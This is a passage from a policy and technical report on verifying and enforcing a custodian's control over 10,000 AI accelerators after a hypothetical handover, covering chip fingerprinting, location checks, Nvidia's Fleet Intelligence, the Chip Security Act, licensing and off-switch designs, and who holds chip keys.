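A chip can answer only while it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method cannot detect a diversion while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The lab's 1,250 servers would not respond from the time staff unplugged them until the custodian connected them again. Replies from the new building would then show where the chips were, but not what anyone had done to them on the way.

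After that, a missing reply could mean a broken chip, a network fault or a theft. The verifier would need records of repairs and retirements to tell these apart.

### Recognising a chip by its imperfections

Because keys might be copied, some researchers have looked for an identity that nobody can copy. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, and these affect how quickly their parts communicate. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes using these differences as a fingerprint in place of the signature.

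Their program makes the small processors inside a GPU race one another to read a shared counter and add one to it. The number each processor reads shows its place in the race. The order differs between chips but stays fairly similar when the same chip repeats the race, so it can serve as a fingerprint. The verifier chooses a number, called a seed, that determines which threads compete and how long each one waits before it starts. A different seed gives a different fingerprint, so an old answer can't be reused for a new seed. The verifier records each chip's fingerprints for many secret seeds in advance. To check a chip later, the verifier sends it an unused seed and compares its answer with the record.

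Tee and Happel ran each of two seeds ten times on each of 24 rented H200s, 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the record and the other two as tests. They matched each test to the closest recorded fingerprint and identified the correct chip 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5). When they ran the test twice and used the better match, they identified every chip correctly (interval 98.5 to 100 per cent).

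Those results are good, but they cover only 24 chips. At the same error rate of 1.2 per cent, each round of checks on 10,000 chips would produce about 120 wrong answers, and the rate would probably be higher because each chip would have many more near neighbours. Tee and Happel expect a larger fleet to need more recorded runs. The recording time looks manageable. At about 2.9 seconds a run, a chip would take about two hours and twenty minutes to record eight runs for each of 365 seeds, enough for one check a day for a year, and all the chips could do this at once.

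The 2.9-second running time is a bigger problem for measuring distance. The verifier has to subtract the program's expected running time and treat the rest as travel time. If the running time varied by 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, the maximum distance would be uncertain by 2,900 km. A cheat who made the program run 1 per cent faster, perhaps by raising the chip's clock speed, would make the chip seem 2,900 km closer than it is. Tee and Happel recognise this danger, and the method needs a much shorter or steadier test before it can replace a signature in the timed exchange.

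Fingerprinting may be more useful in a handover as a separate check that the same chips arrived. Inspectors could record the chips' fingerprints at the lab before the servers were packed and compare them after installation. This would expose a substitute that carried an extracted key. It would work only if fingerprints survived transport, a restart and a change of temperature, none of which Tee and Happel have tested. They also haven't shown that it's impossible to simulate a chip well enough to predict its answers. The comparison would also miss any chips the lab had swapped before the first recording.

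#### Topology certificates

Alpay and Alpay built a different fingerprint for customers who rent GPUs that offer no attestation. Their program measures how long each small processor on the chip takes to reach various parts of memory. The resulting map goes into a topology certificate, a short file that combines summary statistics with hashes of the program and the location measurements. Anyone can check the certificate without a GPU.

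The map was very stable. On an RTX 5090 running at full load for six hours, 358 successive maps each had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first. The test of whether the program can tell chips apart was much weaker. It perfectly distinguished one RTX 5090 from one RTX PRO 6000, but these are different products with different numbers of processors. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this does not establish that the program can distinguish two chips of the same model, and they rely on earlier research for that. A custodian receiving 10,000 identical accelerators would need to distinguish chips of the same model, so Tee and Happel's results are more relevant despite their small sample.

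The map does show what type of chip is present. An H200 has two memory partitions, each serving 66 of its processors. A B200 is two joined pieces of silicon with 74 active processors each, and crossing between them takes about 30 extra clock cycles. A supplier who delivered a cheaper model labeled as a B200 would have to imitate this pattern.

Alpay and Alpay also argue that the certificate prevents relaying, because a stand-in elsewhere could not reproduce the original chip's map. In their B200 test, though, the landmarks timed replies from a network port on the server, while a separate program on the GPU measured the map. Hashing the two results together shows that nobody has changed either since, but not that the GPU was in the machine that answered the landmarks. A former holder could in principle place an ordinary computer near the landmarks and measure the map on a chip somewhere else.

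### What a landmark network would cost

Researchers have already built a version of location verification for the H100, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as rudimentary. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used Google cloud servers as landmarks, so a verifier may be able to rent much of what it needs. The demonstration shows that an H100 can answer a timed challenge, but it doesn't show that the system can withstand someone determined to cheat.

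Published estimates of the cost of a global network differ by a factor of ten or more. The 2024 IAPS report estimated that the whole system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. They attribute both estimates to the 2024 report, but the landmark estimate does not match the report's calculations.

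The original report assumed several dozen landmark servers at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. For 36 servers over three years, that comes to between $270,000 and $810,000, which agrees with the total of under $1 million. The larger figure matches another IAPS estimate, quoted by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The smaller network was meant only to check that chips were outside restricted countries, while the larger one would have servers near the world's main data centres.

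The difference in price hardly matters for a single handover. Five landmarks around the custodian's building would cost $125,000 a year even at the higher price, compared with roughly $300 million for the chips.

Estimates of the time required also vary. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those that could be ready in about a year. Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years. The time depends largely on whether a firmware update is enough. The optimistic estimates assume that existing chips already contain a suitable key and the hardware to use it, but new hardware might be needed to resist an attacker with physical access.

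### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now has a location tool in use, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a way for data-centre operators to monitor the condition and inventory of their GPUs. *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that customers install the software themselves and that it estimates location from the delay in communicating with servers run by Nvidia. An Nvidia official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based location services. Nvidia planned to publish the code so that outside researchers could examine it. TechInformed reported that the location feature would come first to Blackwell chips, while Nvidia looked into options for older ones.

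The tool was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use it. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, these providers must verify which chips they have and where they are, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Moran notes that Nvidia did not name the providers, though the rule could affect firms such as IREN in Australia and Nebius in the Netherlands.

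Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is ten times the number in the hypothetical transfer, so the transfer should not be too large for Fleet Intelligence to handle.

The main weakness of Fleet Intelligence for a handover is that it depends on both the operator of the machines, who installs the software, and Nvidia, which runs the servers that measure the delay. A custodian could install the software as soon as the machines arrived and give the results to other governments, but those governments would have to trust both the custodian's installation and Nvidia's measurements. A government that did not trust an American company would want its own landmarks. Nvidia's coverage figure measures how many chips run the software, not how well the software would detect deception by the operator.

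### The Chip Security Act

A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require such checks for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives introduced a companion bill a few days later. The original version would have required location verification on export-controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have one year to ensure that covered chips sent abroad had a "chip security mechanism" for detecting illegal diversion. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Either timed location checks or periodic audits of the customer's site would satisfy the requirement, and the department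 would choose the mechanism.

The bill does not require a kill switch (a function for disabling a chip remotely), and timed location checks do not need one. Transformer reports that Nvidia nevertheless sees tracking and backdoors as the same commercial problem, because both make foreign customers trust its chips less. China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over fears that its H20 chip contained tracking and remote shutdown functions. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors. In a handover, not having a kill switch is an advantage, because a location check that cannot stop a chip gives outsiders no power over the custodian's machines.

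#### The case for the bill

Supporters point to the scale of smuggling. AI Frontiers cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled GPUs into China in 2024, although the true number could have been anywhere from tens of thousands to a million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. But a congressman quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* said Huang conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had reached China. The agency that enforces export controls has few staff, and supporters argue that even imperfect location data would help it decide where to send them.

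Supporters also say the checks reveal little. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that timing gives only a rough location and exposes nothing about the customer's work. Critics compare the proposal to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme that would have given officials built-in access to encrypted communications. The comparison seems weak for timing alone, which reads no data, but stronger for a version that also restricts what a chip can do.

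#### The case against it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That November, Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the outlet's questions, so the claim rests on his word.

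Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than either statement. Nvidia already estimates the locations of many chips and now requires some customers to take part, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The industry's objection is stronger if the law requires a system that a hostile state cannot fool, because nobody has demonstrated one. The standard in the committee's text is reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves the Commerce Department to decide how much resistance to cheating is enough.

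Opponents also fear that tracked chips would drive buyers to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. That risk depends on the quality and quantity of the chips those suppliers can offer, and Transformer judged them far behind in both when it reported on the bill in 2025. Supporters answer that tracking could help American exporters by making the government more willing to approve sales to countries where it worries about smuggling.

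Rehman argues that the bill is too weak. It calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced, so an owner who knows when one is coming can move chips in or out beforehand. She also thinks a year is too long to wait, given the pace of AI development.

#### Its progress, and its use in a handover

By early December 2026 the bill had become part of negotiations over the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On the morning of 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate who estimated the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip measures passing at up to 65 per cent. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that later that day the chairman of the Senate Banking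 Committee gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in the final package. The same people said the text had changed very little. As of 4 December the Act was not yet law, because the defence bill still had to pass.

If the Act becomes law, how much it helps with a handover will depend on what the Commerce Department chooses to require. Timed checks would put the necessary firmware on many chips, and a custodian could use it for its own checks, whereas site audits would not add any firmware. The committee's version also covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. It would not apply to an American lab that handed its accelerators to a custodian in the United States, so the lab and the custodian would have to arrange their own landmarks.

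## Can a chip be made to work only with the custodian's permission?

An attestation report or a timed reply describes a chip only when the chip signs it, whereas a usage limit applies all the time. Suppose each of the 10,000 accelerators stops unless it has a current operating licence, which only the custodian can sign. The custodian then doesn't have to catch the former holder using a chip in secret, because the chip will stop when its last licence runs out.

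A permission requirement would also apply to chips that the custodian has never seen. If the lab hid 2,000 accelerators that needed the same signature as the transferred chips, they would stop working without it. Reports from the transferred chips could not disable the hidden ones.

The reasoning fails if a chip can run without a licence, if anyone else can sign one, or if licences from before the handover are still valid. Even when the reasoning holds, a licence shows only that the custodian agreed to let the chip run, not that it agreed to a particular job. In the earlier example, the administrator who secretly ran a job at night could have used a licence that the custodian had signed for its own work. A licence is therefore strong evidence that the custodian can stop the chips, but much weaker evidence that nobody else is using them.

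### Offline licensing

In offline licensing, a chip checks its own licence without needing a network connection. Researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) outlined the idea. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, then designed a minimal version that existing chips might be able to run after a firmware update.

The licence is a small file containing one chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace the chip's work. The licensing authority signs the file. In Petrie's design for export controls that authority is a regulator, and in a handover it would be the custodian. His example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an H100.

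The chip then follows these steps:

1. It starts up and checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware.
2. It searches its memory for a licence with its own identity, a valid signature and a higher number than any licence it has used before.
3. If there is no such licence, it returns an error and refuses to compute.
4. If there is one, it permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a usage counter.
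5. It subtracts from the counter as it runs. At zero it halts and searches for another licence.

The chip has to record used licences in memory that its holder cannot rewrite. If it used ordinary flash memory, the holder could copy the contents and run the chip until the licence was used up. The holder could then restore the copy, and the chip would accept the same licence again. Signing the record would not prevent this, because the old record would also have a valid signature.

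Petrie suggests using fuses, which nobody can restore once the chip burns them. A current chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, 100 fuses over a five-year life would allow a new licence only once every 18 days. A chip without enough secure memory could instead send a request containing a random number each time it starts, and accept only a licence issued in response to that request.

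#### Restoring old firmware

A former holder might try to avoid the licence check by installing older firmware that predates licensing. That firmware still has a valid signature from the manufacturer, so a chip that checked only signatures would accept it. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number in permanent memory. The number can only increase, and the chip refuses any firmware with a lower version number.

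Someone still has to raise the number when installing the licensing firmware. In a handover, that might be the former holder's own staff, so the custodian should check the number on every chip. Petrie suggests including the number in the attestation report. If a later version turned out to have a flaw, every chip whose minimum still allowed that version would remain vulnerable until someone raised its number again.

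According to Petrie, Nvidia's description of the H100 mentions signature checks and rollback protection, which implies that the chip has the hardware that offline licensing needs most. The description doesn't specify how much secure memory is free for recording licences.

#### Counting cycles, operations or days

An allowance of clock cycles limits how much work a chip can do, however long it takes. A licence could instead expire on a set date. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Representative Bill Foster describes licences that last six months. Each time a chip started, it would compare its licence's expiry date with a trusted timer, which Foster says Nvidia's GPU modules already contain. If the chip checked only at start-up, it could keep running past that date until somebody restarted it, so the firmware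 would also need to check during operation.

A chip could also count arithmetic operations, which are closer to what treaties on AI training would limit. Ansari reports that the H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the cheapest form of metering but the easiest for an adversary to defeat. To counter tampering, Petrie proposes taking several readings and comparing them. If they disagree, the chip should cancel its remaining allowance so that the holder can't keep trying.

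#### When the licence runs out

A chip without a licence can stop or slow down. RAND's version of offline licensing would slow it to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so if a custodian's licence lapsed by accident, staff could still reach the chip and run small tests. But 10,000 chips at 1 per cent are as fast as 100 chips at full speed. They would take about 117 days to finish a training run of 10^24 operations, instead of 28 hours at full speed. A former holder that still controlled the chips would have lost most, but not all, of their value.

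### Embedded off-switches

Defeating a firmware licence check once unlocks the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip, each with its own licence check. Each block performs a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as sending data left or right according to its address. When a block's licensed allowance runs out, it stops doing that work and the chip's calculations go wrong. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

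A block's allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. Each block generates a random 128-bit nonce, and the chip sends all the nonces to the licensing authority, which signs a licence for each nonce. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry, adds to its allowance, and subtracts one for each operation it performs.

This arrangement suits chips being shipped to a custodian. Unplugging the servers wipes every allowance, and the lab cannot save licences for later because each one is valid only for a nonce that the block has just generated. The chips would therefore arrive unable to work until the licensing authority approved them. But the public key is built into the silicon, so the custodian could not replace it with its own. To control the licensing, the custodian would have to be the authority already or take over the matching private key.

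Petrie estimates that the blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The total is then

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the blocks' share of the chip's transistors, not of its area. The two shares are equal only if transistors in the blocks are as dense as the chip's average. The estimate also leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences. Even so, blocks three times as large as Petrie assumes would occupy only 1.5 per cent of the chip.

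Handling the licences could be harder than fitting the blocks on the chip. Petrie expects each chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, but 10,000 nonces of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes, so his figure better fits a chip with several hundred blocks. For 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, the custodian would have to sign 100 million licences at every renewal. Daily renewal would mean about 1,200 signatures a second. A computer can do that, but the operator of a highly secure data centre may not want so much random-looking data leaving the building, since someone could hide stolen information in it.

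Faulty blocks are another risk. If one block in a million failed, about 100 would fail across the transfer, and nearly 100 chips might start producing errors. Petrie thinks manufacturers can manage this with the methods they use for other repeated circuits.

He also suggests mixing several kinds of block, so that one mathematical or engineering discovery would not unlock them all. In one kind, which uses no cryptography, the factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. Each licence must contain 50 of those bits, chosen at random by the block. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits of the next licence, which gives 2^25 possibilities. With a one-second delay after each guess, trying them all would take about a year.

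### How long could the former holder keep running?

Suppose the hypothetical lab's chips stay in its building and use seven-day licences. At noon on Monday, the custodian becomes the only party that can sign new ones. If every chip received a fresh licence just before noon, the lab could keep running them until the following Monday. The most work it could do is

chips × speed × time = 10,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 604,800 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

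That is enough for six training runs at the draft treaty's limit, or three if the chips run at half their top speed. If the chips had renewed their licences at different times during the week, the licences would have half a week left on average, and the lab could do half as much training.

Shorter licences reduce this exposure, but they also give the custodian less time to fix a failed signing service before its own chips' licences run out. When they do, the chips will stop, and any training job in progress will lose the work done since its last saved copy. The table assumes that the custodian renews each licence halfway through and that no chip has more than one full term remaining at any time.

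| Licence term | Most work the former holder could do after the handover | Longest signing failure that never stops a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.5 × 10^23 operations | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 6.0 × 10^24 | 3.5 days |
| 3 months | 7.8 × 10^25 | About 6 weeks |
| 6 months, as Foster suggests | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3 months |

Only the one-day licence keeps the lab below 10^24 operations, because the chips would reach that total in about 28 hours at top speed. With six-month licences, the lab could complete more than 150 runs of that size before the last chip stopped.

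Renewing licences more often would let chips survive longer failures without needing longer licences. If the custodian renewed two-day licences every hour, a failure would have to last at least 47 hours to stop a chip. The version that burns a fuse for each licence could not renew that often. With renewals 18 days apart, a chip would need 21-day licences to survive a three-day failure, and the lab could do 1.8 × 10^25 operations in that time. Petrie recommends that licences for embedded off-switches last for days, which would leave time to send them by satellite or carry them in on a storage device.

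Licences issued before and after a handover can differ in length, because the lab's exposure depends on the last licences it received and the custodian's protection against failures depends on the ones it signs later. The parties could agree to one-day licences for the final month before the handover and longer ones afterwards. Someone other than the lab would have to sign the one-day licences, because otherwise the lab could issue itself a longer one.

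#### Saved licences

The calculation also assumes that the lab has no unused licences. With offline licensing, the lab might have saved a dozen seven-day licences and could keep running for another twelve weeks. Petrie suggests that the authority should demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones.

The custodian can also use the numbering rule to cancel licences the lab has saved. A chip rejects any licence whose number is not higher than the last one it used. If the lab's saved licences are numbered 41 to 52, the custodian can load number 53, and the chip will never accept the saved ones. A counter made of fuses would use up one fuse for each number it skipped. The custodian has to be able to load the licence, so this wouldn't work on chips that the lab had hidden.

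Shipping affects each kind of licence differently. A licence with an expiry date keeps running down while the server is in transit. In Petrie's offline design, switching a chip off cancels the rest of the current licence, but saved licences remain usable. With embedded off-switches, no licence remains usable after shipping.

Losing the allowance at shutdown could also help to expose the administrator who ran a job at night. If a chip lost its allowance whenever someone reset it or reassigned it to another virtual machine, the administrator would need a new licence from the custodian before starting the unauthorised job. Petrie's designs specify that the allowance is lost only when the chip loses power, so the firmware would also have to clear it at other resets and at reassignment.

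### The guarantee processor

An operating licence controls only whether a chip runs. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design, FlexHEG, that could also control what the chip runs. It would seal each accelerator and its memory in a protective enclosure with a second, secure processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could inspect, block, encrypt or sign it.

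Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call this arrangement an interlock. An interlock handles the chip's data directly, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on what the chip reports about its work. A separate monitor that measured power use, for example, would have to infer what the chip was doing. Petrie and Aarne think a company other than the manufacturer might be able to build an interlock by replacing the chip's network card.

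The proposed rules include:

- a maximum number of operations in one training run;
- a maximum number of chips in one cluster;
- a current licence for any job above a certain size;
- encryption that lets a finished model run only on specified chips.

None of these proves who controls the chips. For a handover, a more useful rule would be that the accelerators accept only jobs the custodian has signed. The guarantee processor could enforce this, since it could read incoming commands and check signatures. An administrator who restarted the servers at night could then switch the accelerators off but not give them work. The interlock would have to cover the connection to the server's own processor as well as the network, because that processor loads jobs onto the accelerators.

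#### Changing the rules

The guarantee processor would accept new rules only as signed firmware updates. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would require signatures from several authorised parties. A chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working. The interval would be adjustable, and a handover would probably need a shorter one.

Owners might fear that each update would be more restrictive than the last. The 2024 proposal therefore suggests letting any chip return permanently to a basic set of rules, which might limit only the size of clusters. In a handover, however, a former holder that still had some of the chips could return them to the basic rules and run them in small clusters without anyone's permission. To prevent that, the basic rules would also have to require the custodian's signature.

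#### Doing without new hardware

Petrie and Aarne describe a simpler arrangement that combines attestation with licensing firmware. Software would record what the chips had done, and the authority would renew their licences only after seeing evidence that they had followed the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes requiring governed hardware to attest its compliance to a licensing authority at regular intervals. A custodian could refuse to renew a chip's licence until it received a valid report containing the hash of the custodian's virtual machine. The former holder could still run something else between reports, but any chip that could not produce the right report would stop working when its licence expired.

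#### Speed and cost

According to Ansari, nobody has published a measurement of how much an interlock would slow an accelerator. A training cluster moves enormous amounts of data between chips, and all of it would have to pass through the guarantee processors. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would consider an extra cost of more than 1 or 2 per cent a significant burden, but might accept 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation and 20 per cent with high-level political support. For chips worth about $310 million, 1 per cent is about $3 million and 20 per cent is about $62 million.

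Existing security features may also interfere. A guarantee processor in a spare expansion slot could read an accelerator's memory directly, but Nvidia's confidential computing currently blocks outside devices from doing that. A custodian that wanted both confidential computing and direct memory access for the guarantee processor would need Nvidia to change the feature.

### Limits on connections between chips

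Another way to restrict what someone can do with a chip is to limit which other chips it can work with. Large training runs need thousands of accelerators that exchange data quickly. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) proposes limiting high-speed communication to a certain number of chips. The exporter could change that number as training methods changed.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests selling chips in fixed sets. A set might consist of the eight accelerators in one server, which would communicate with one another at full speed but with all other chips only slowly. Encryption could enforce this if the chips in a set shared keys and refused fast connections with any chip that lacked them. O'Gara and colleagues also propose encrypted connections, both to verify which chips are in a cluster and to limit how many can join it.

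Fixed sets would divide the chips in the hypothetical transfer into 1,250 separate groups. If the lab had kept some chips back, it could not connect them at full speed to the transferred ones. If it regained access to a few servers, it would have a few small groups and not part of a large cluster. But the limit applies no matter who controls the chips, so it is not evidence that control has changed. It would also restrict the custodian, unless the custodian could lift it.

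#### Training over slow links

Newer training methods weaken the limit because they need less communication. In ordinary training, groups of chips each process part of the data and combine their results after every step. In low-communication training, each group takes many steps on its own before the groups combine their changes to the model.

For a model with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, a complete set of changes comes to 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. Over a link of one gigabit a second, sending it takes 160 seconds and receiving the combined result takes another 160. If a training step takes two seconds, the run takes about 160 times as long as it would with instant communication if the groups communicate after every step, but only about a third longer if they communicate after every 500 steps. With less frequent communication, the model may learn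 less from each step, but a former holder might well accept that.

Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to governing AI through hardware. A lower speed limit would restore some of the delay, but chips also need outside connections to load data and return results. A connection limit does even less to prevent people from using finished models. If a model fits on the eight chips of one set, that set can answer users' questions without communicating with other sets.

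### What has anyone built?

None of these designs is ready for a custodian to use. Ansari's April 2026 survey lists on-chip metering as still requiring research and development, its category for plausible mechanisms that have no working prototype.

| Design | What exists |
|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A design with no reported prototype; Petrie estimated three months for a first version and six for a sturdier one |
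| Embedded off-switches | A paper design with no reported prototype |
| Guarantee processor | A prototype that measures power use, and a demonstration under construction in 2024; no reported version meets the full security requirements |
| Metering | Debugging counters on existing chips; no reported prototype that resists tampering |
| Limits on connections | Encrypted links on Nvidia's Blackwell chips; no reported prototype that uses them to enforce fixed sets |

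The 2024 demonstration of a guarantee processor used ordinary components and open-source designs, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues expected each unit to cost less than $5,000. They meant it as a starting point for other researchers, not as a secure product. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends building the real processor from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two existing open-source security designs, rather than from scratch.

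Later work has developed the idea of licensing in more detail but has not produced the hardware. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents, separates a slow process in which people decide on a licence from a fast one in which the chip enforces its budget. A custodian could use the same division, with officials approving an allowance each week and the hardware continuously counting use against it. The model assumes that suitable hardware exists.

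Parts of the mechanism have commercial precedents. CNAS notes that some firms already sell chips with operating licences that let the seller deactivate certain features remotely. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs, and Petrie thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler than that, because the chip would not have to detect what kind of job it was running. These examples make his estimate of a few months for a first version believable, but they are weak evidence about whether that version would survive an attack by a state or a large lab.

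### Foster's licensing proposal

In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act took up tracking. In his FAR.AI talk, Foster said that for time-limited licences, the bill as introduced required only a study.

Foster now plans to return to the second part with a stricter proposal in 2027, according to Infobae, a news site that relayed his interview with MIT Technology Review. The proposal would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

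Foster's main concern is smuggling. In the talk he described a data centre in Singapore that Nvidia had inspected and approved, but that was empty when Nvidia's staff returned soon afterwards. Tracking would reveal that the chips had gone, and they would eventually become useless if their licence wasn't renewed. He also wants governments to use each renewal to ask owners what they are doing with their chips.

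Licensing works only if nobody can bypass the signature check at start-up. He acknowledged that it was unresolved whether a debugging mode allows this, and Nvidia's public documents seemed inconsistent to him on the point. He said that exported chips must not have such a mode. A custodian could check for it on chips that support attestation, because their attestation reports include the debug status.

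Foster, a Democrat, will be in the majority when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Democratic majority improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but remote disablement is the feature that the industry and its foreign customers object to most.

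If passed, the bill could lead manufacturers to put licensing firmware on many chips, and a handover could use it. But Foster wants a group of allied governments to issue the licences, so a chip that kept running would show that those governments had agreed, but not that the custodian had. Either the custodian would have to help sign the licences, or the firmware would have to require a second licence that only the custodian could sign.

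## Who holds the keys, and can they be handed over?

At least eight keys and authorities, including the licence-signing key, give someone power over a chip. The table lists them for an Nvidia data-centre accelerator such as the H100. Two of them, the licence-signing key and the owner's key, so far exist only in proposals or on other kinds of device.

| Key or authority | Who holds it today | Can anyone change it after manufacture? | What could a party that kept it still do? |
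|---|---|---|---|
| Fused identity key | The chip itself | No | With a copy, answer attestation requests and location checks in the chip's place |
| Maker's root certificate key | Nvidia | Not on the chip, but a verifier can keep its own record of genuine chips | Certify a counterfeit |
| Firmware signing key | Nvidia | A buyer has no documented way to replace it | Sign firmware with a hidden way in, which the chip would accept |
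| Certificate revocation | Nvidia's online service | A verifier can keep its own list | Make genuine chips fail checks, or leave a stolen key valid |
| Reference measurements | Nvidia | A verifier can keep its own list | Make altered firmware look approved |
| Licence signing key | Nobody yet | Yes if the public key is in firmware, no if it is in the silicon | Let chips run, or let them stop |
| Owner's key | Nobody yet | Yes | Choose which firmware runs, from what the maker has signed |
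| Server-management credentials | Whoever operates the servers | Yes | Switch servers off, reinstall software, reassign chips |

A lab that bought its chips from Nvidia holds only the server-management credentials, all of which the custodian can replace. The lab never had Nvidia's keys, so it cannot hand them over.

The firmware signing key gives its holder the most power. Firmware typically has full access to a machine's memory, processors, voltage regulators and fans, according to IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices*. Gu and colleagues found that some of the H100's firmware comes bundled with the driver. A custodian that installs a routine driver update also installs whatever firmware Nvidia has included.

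There is also more than one firmware signing key. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator has components from several manufacturers, and many of these run their own firmware. In some systems, a separate Microchip controller checks the firmware of the H100's security processor at start-up. A verifier would need to know who can sign firmware for each of these parts.

But a signing key is useless to someone who cannot get the signed firmware onto the chip. If the custodian has the chips in its own building and refuses all updates, Nvidia cannot use its key to change them, but known security flaws also stay unrepaired. If the chips are still in the lab's building, the lab's technicians might be able to install any version that Nvidia has signed and that the chip's rollback protection allows.

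The root certificate, revocation and reference measurements affect what a verifier concludes about a chip but don't change what the chip does. Nvidia does not support attestation certificates from anyone else on its external roots of trust (NVIDIA, 2025), so a custodian can't simply substitute its own. The custodian can, however, record the public identity key of each of the 10,000 chips when they arrive, which takes about a megabyte, and afterwards accept reports only from those keys. This check would catch a counterfeit that Nvidia certified later, but not one that was already in the shipment.

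Nobody outside the factory can confirm that no copies of the fused identity keys exist. NVIDIA states in its documentation for GB200 switch systems that only the devices themselves hold their identity keys, but a custodian has to trust the company on this.

### How a chip changes owner

The closest thing today to a cryptographic handover comes from the used-server trade. Some manufacturers let a buyer burn its own code-signing key into a device's fuses, so the device runs only firmware the buyer has approved. This is secure, but it permanently ties the device to one owner. *Device Ownership Transfer*, from CHIPS Alliance, an industry group that develops open-source chip designs, gives this as one reason companies cannot safely resell refurbished servers.

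OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, has a protocol that allows the owner to change. Suppose each of the hypothetical lab's accelerators contained one. Under the endorsed transfer in a draft specification by OpenTitan, each chip would change hands as follows:

1. The custodian generates its own keys on its own equipment and gives the lab the public half of its owner key.
2. The lab reads a random 64-bit number, the ownership nonce, from the chip. It signs an unlock command containing that number, the chip's device number and the custodian's public key, and restarts the chip. The chip checks the signature and stores a hash of the custodian's key. It will now accept only the custodian as its next owner.
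3. The lab delivers the chip.
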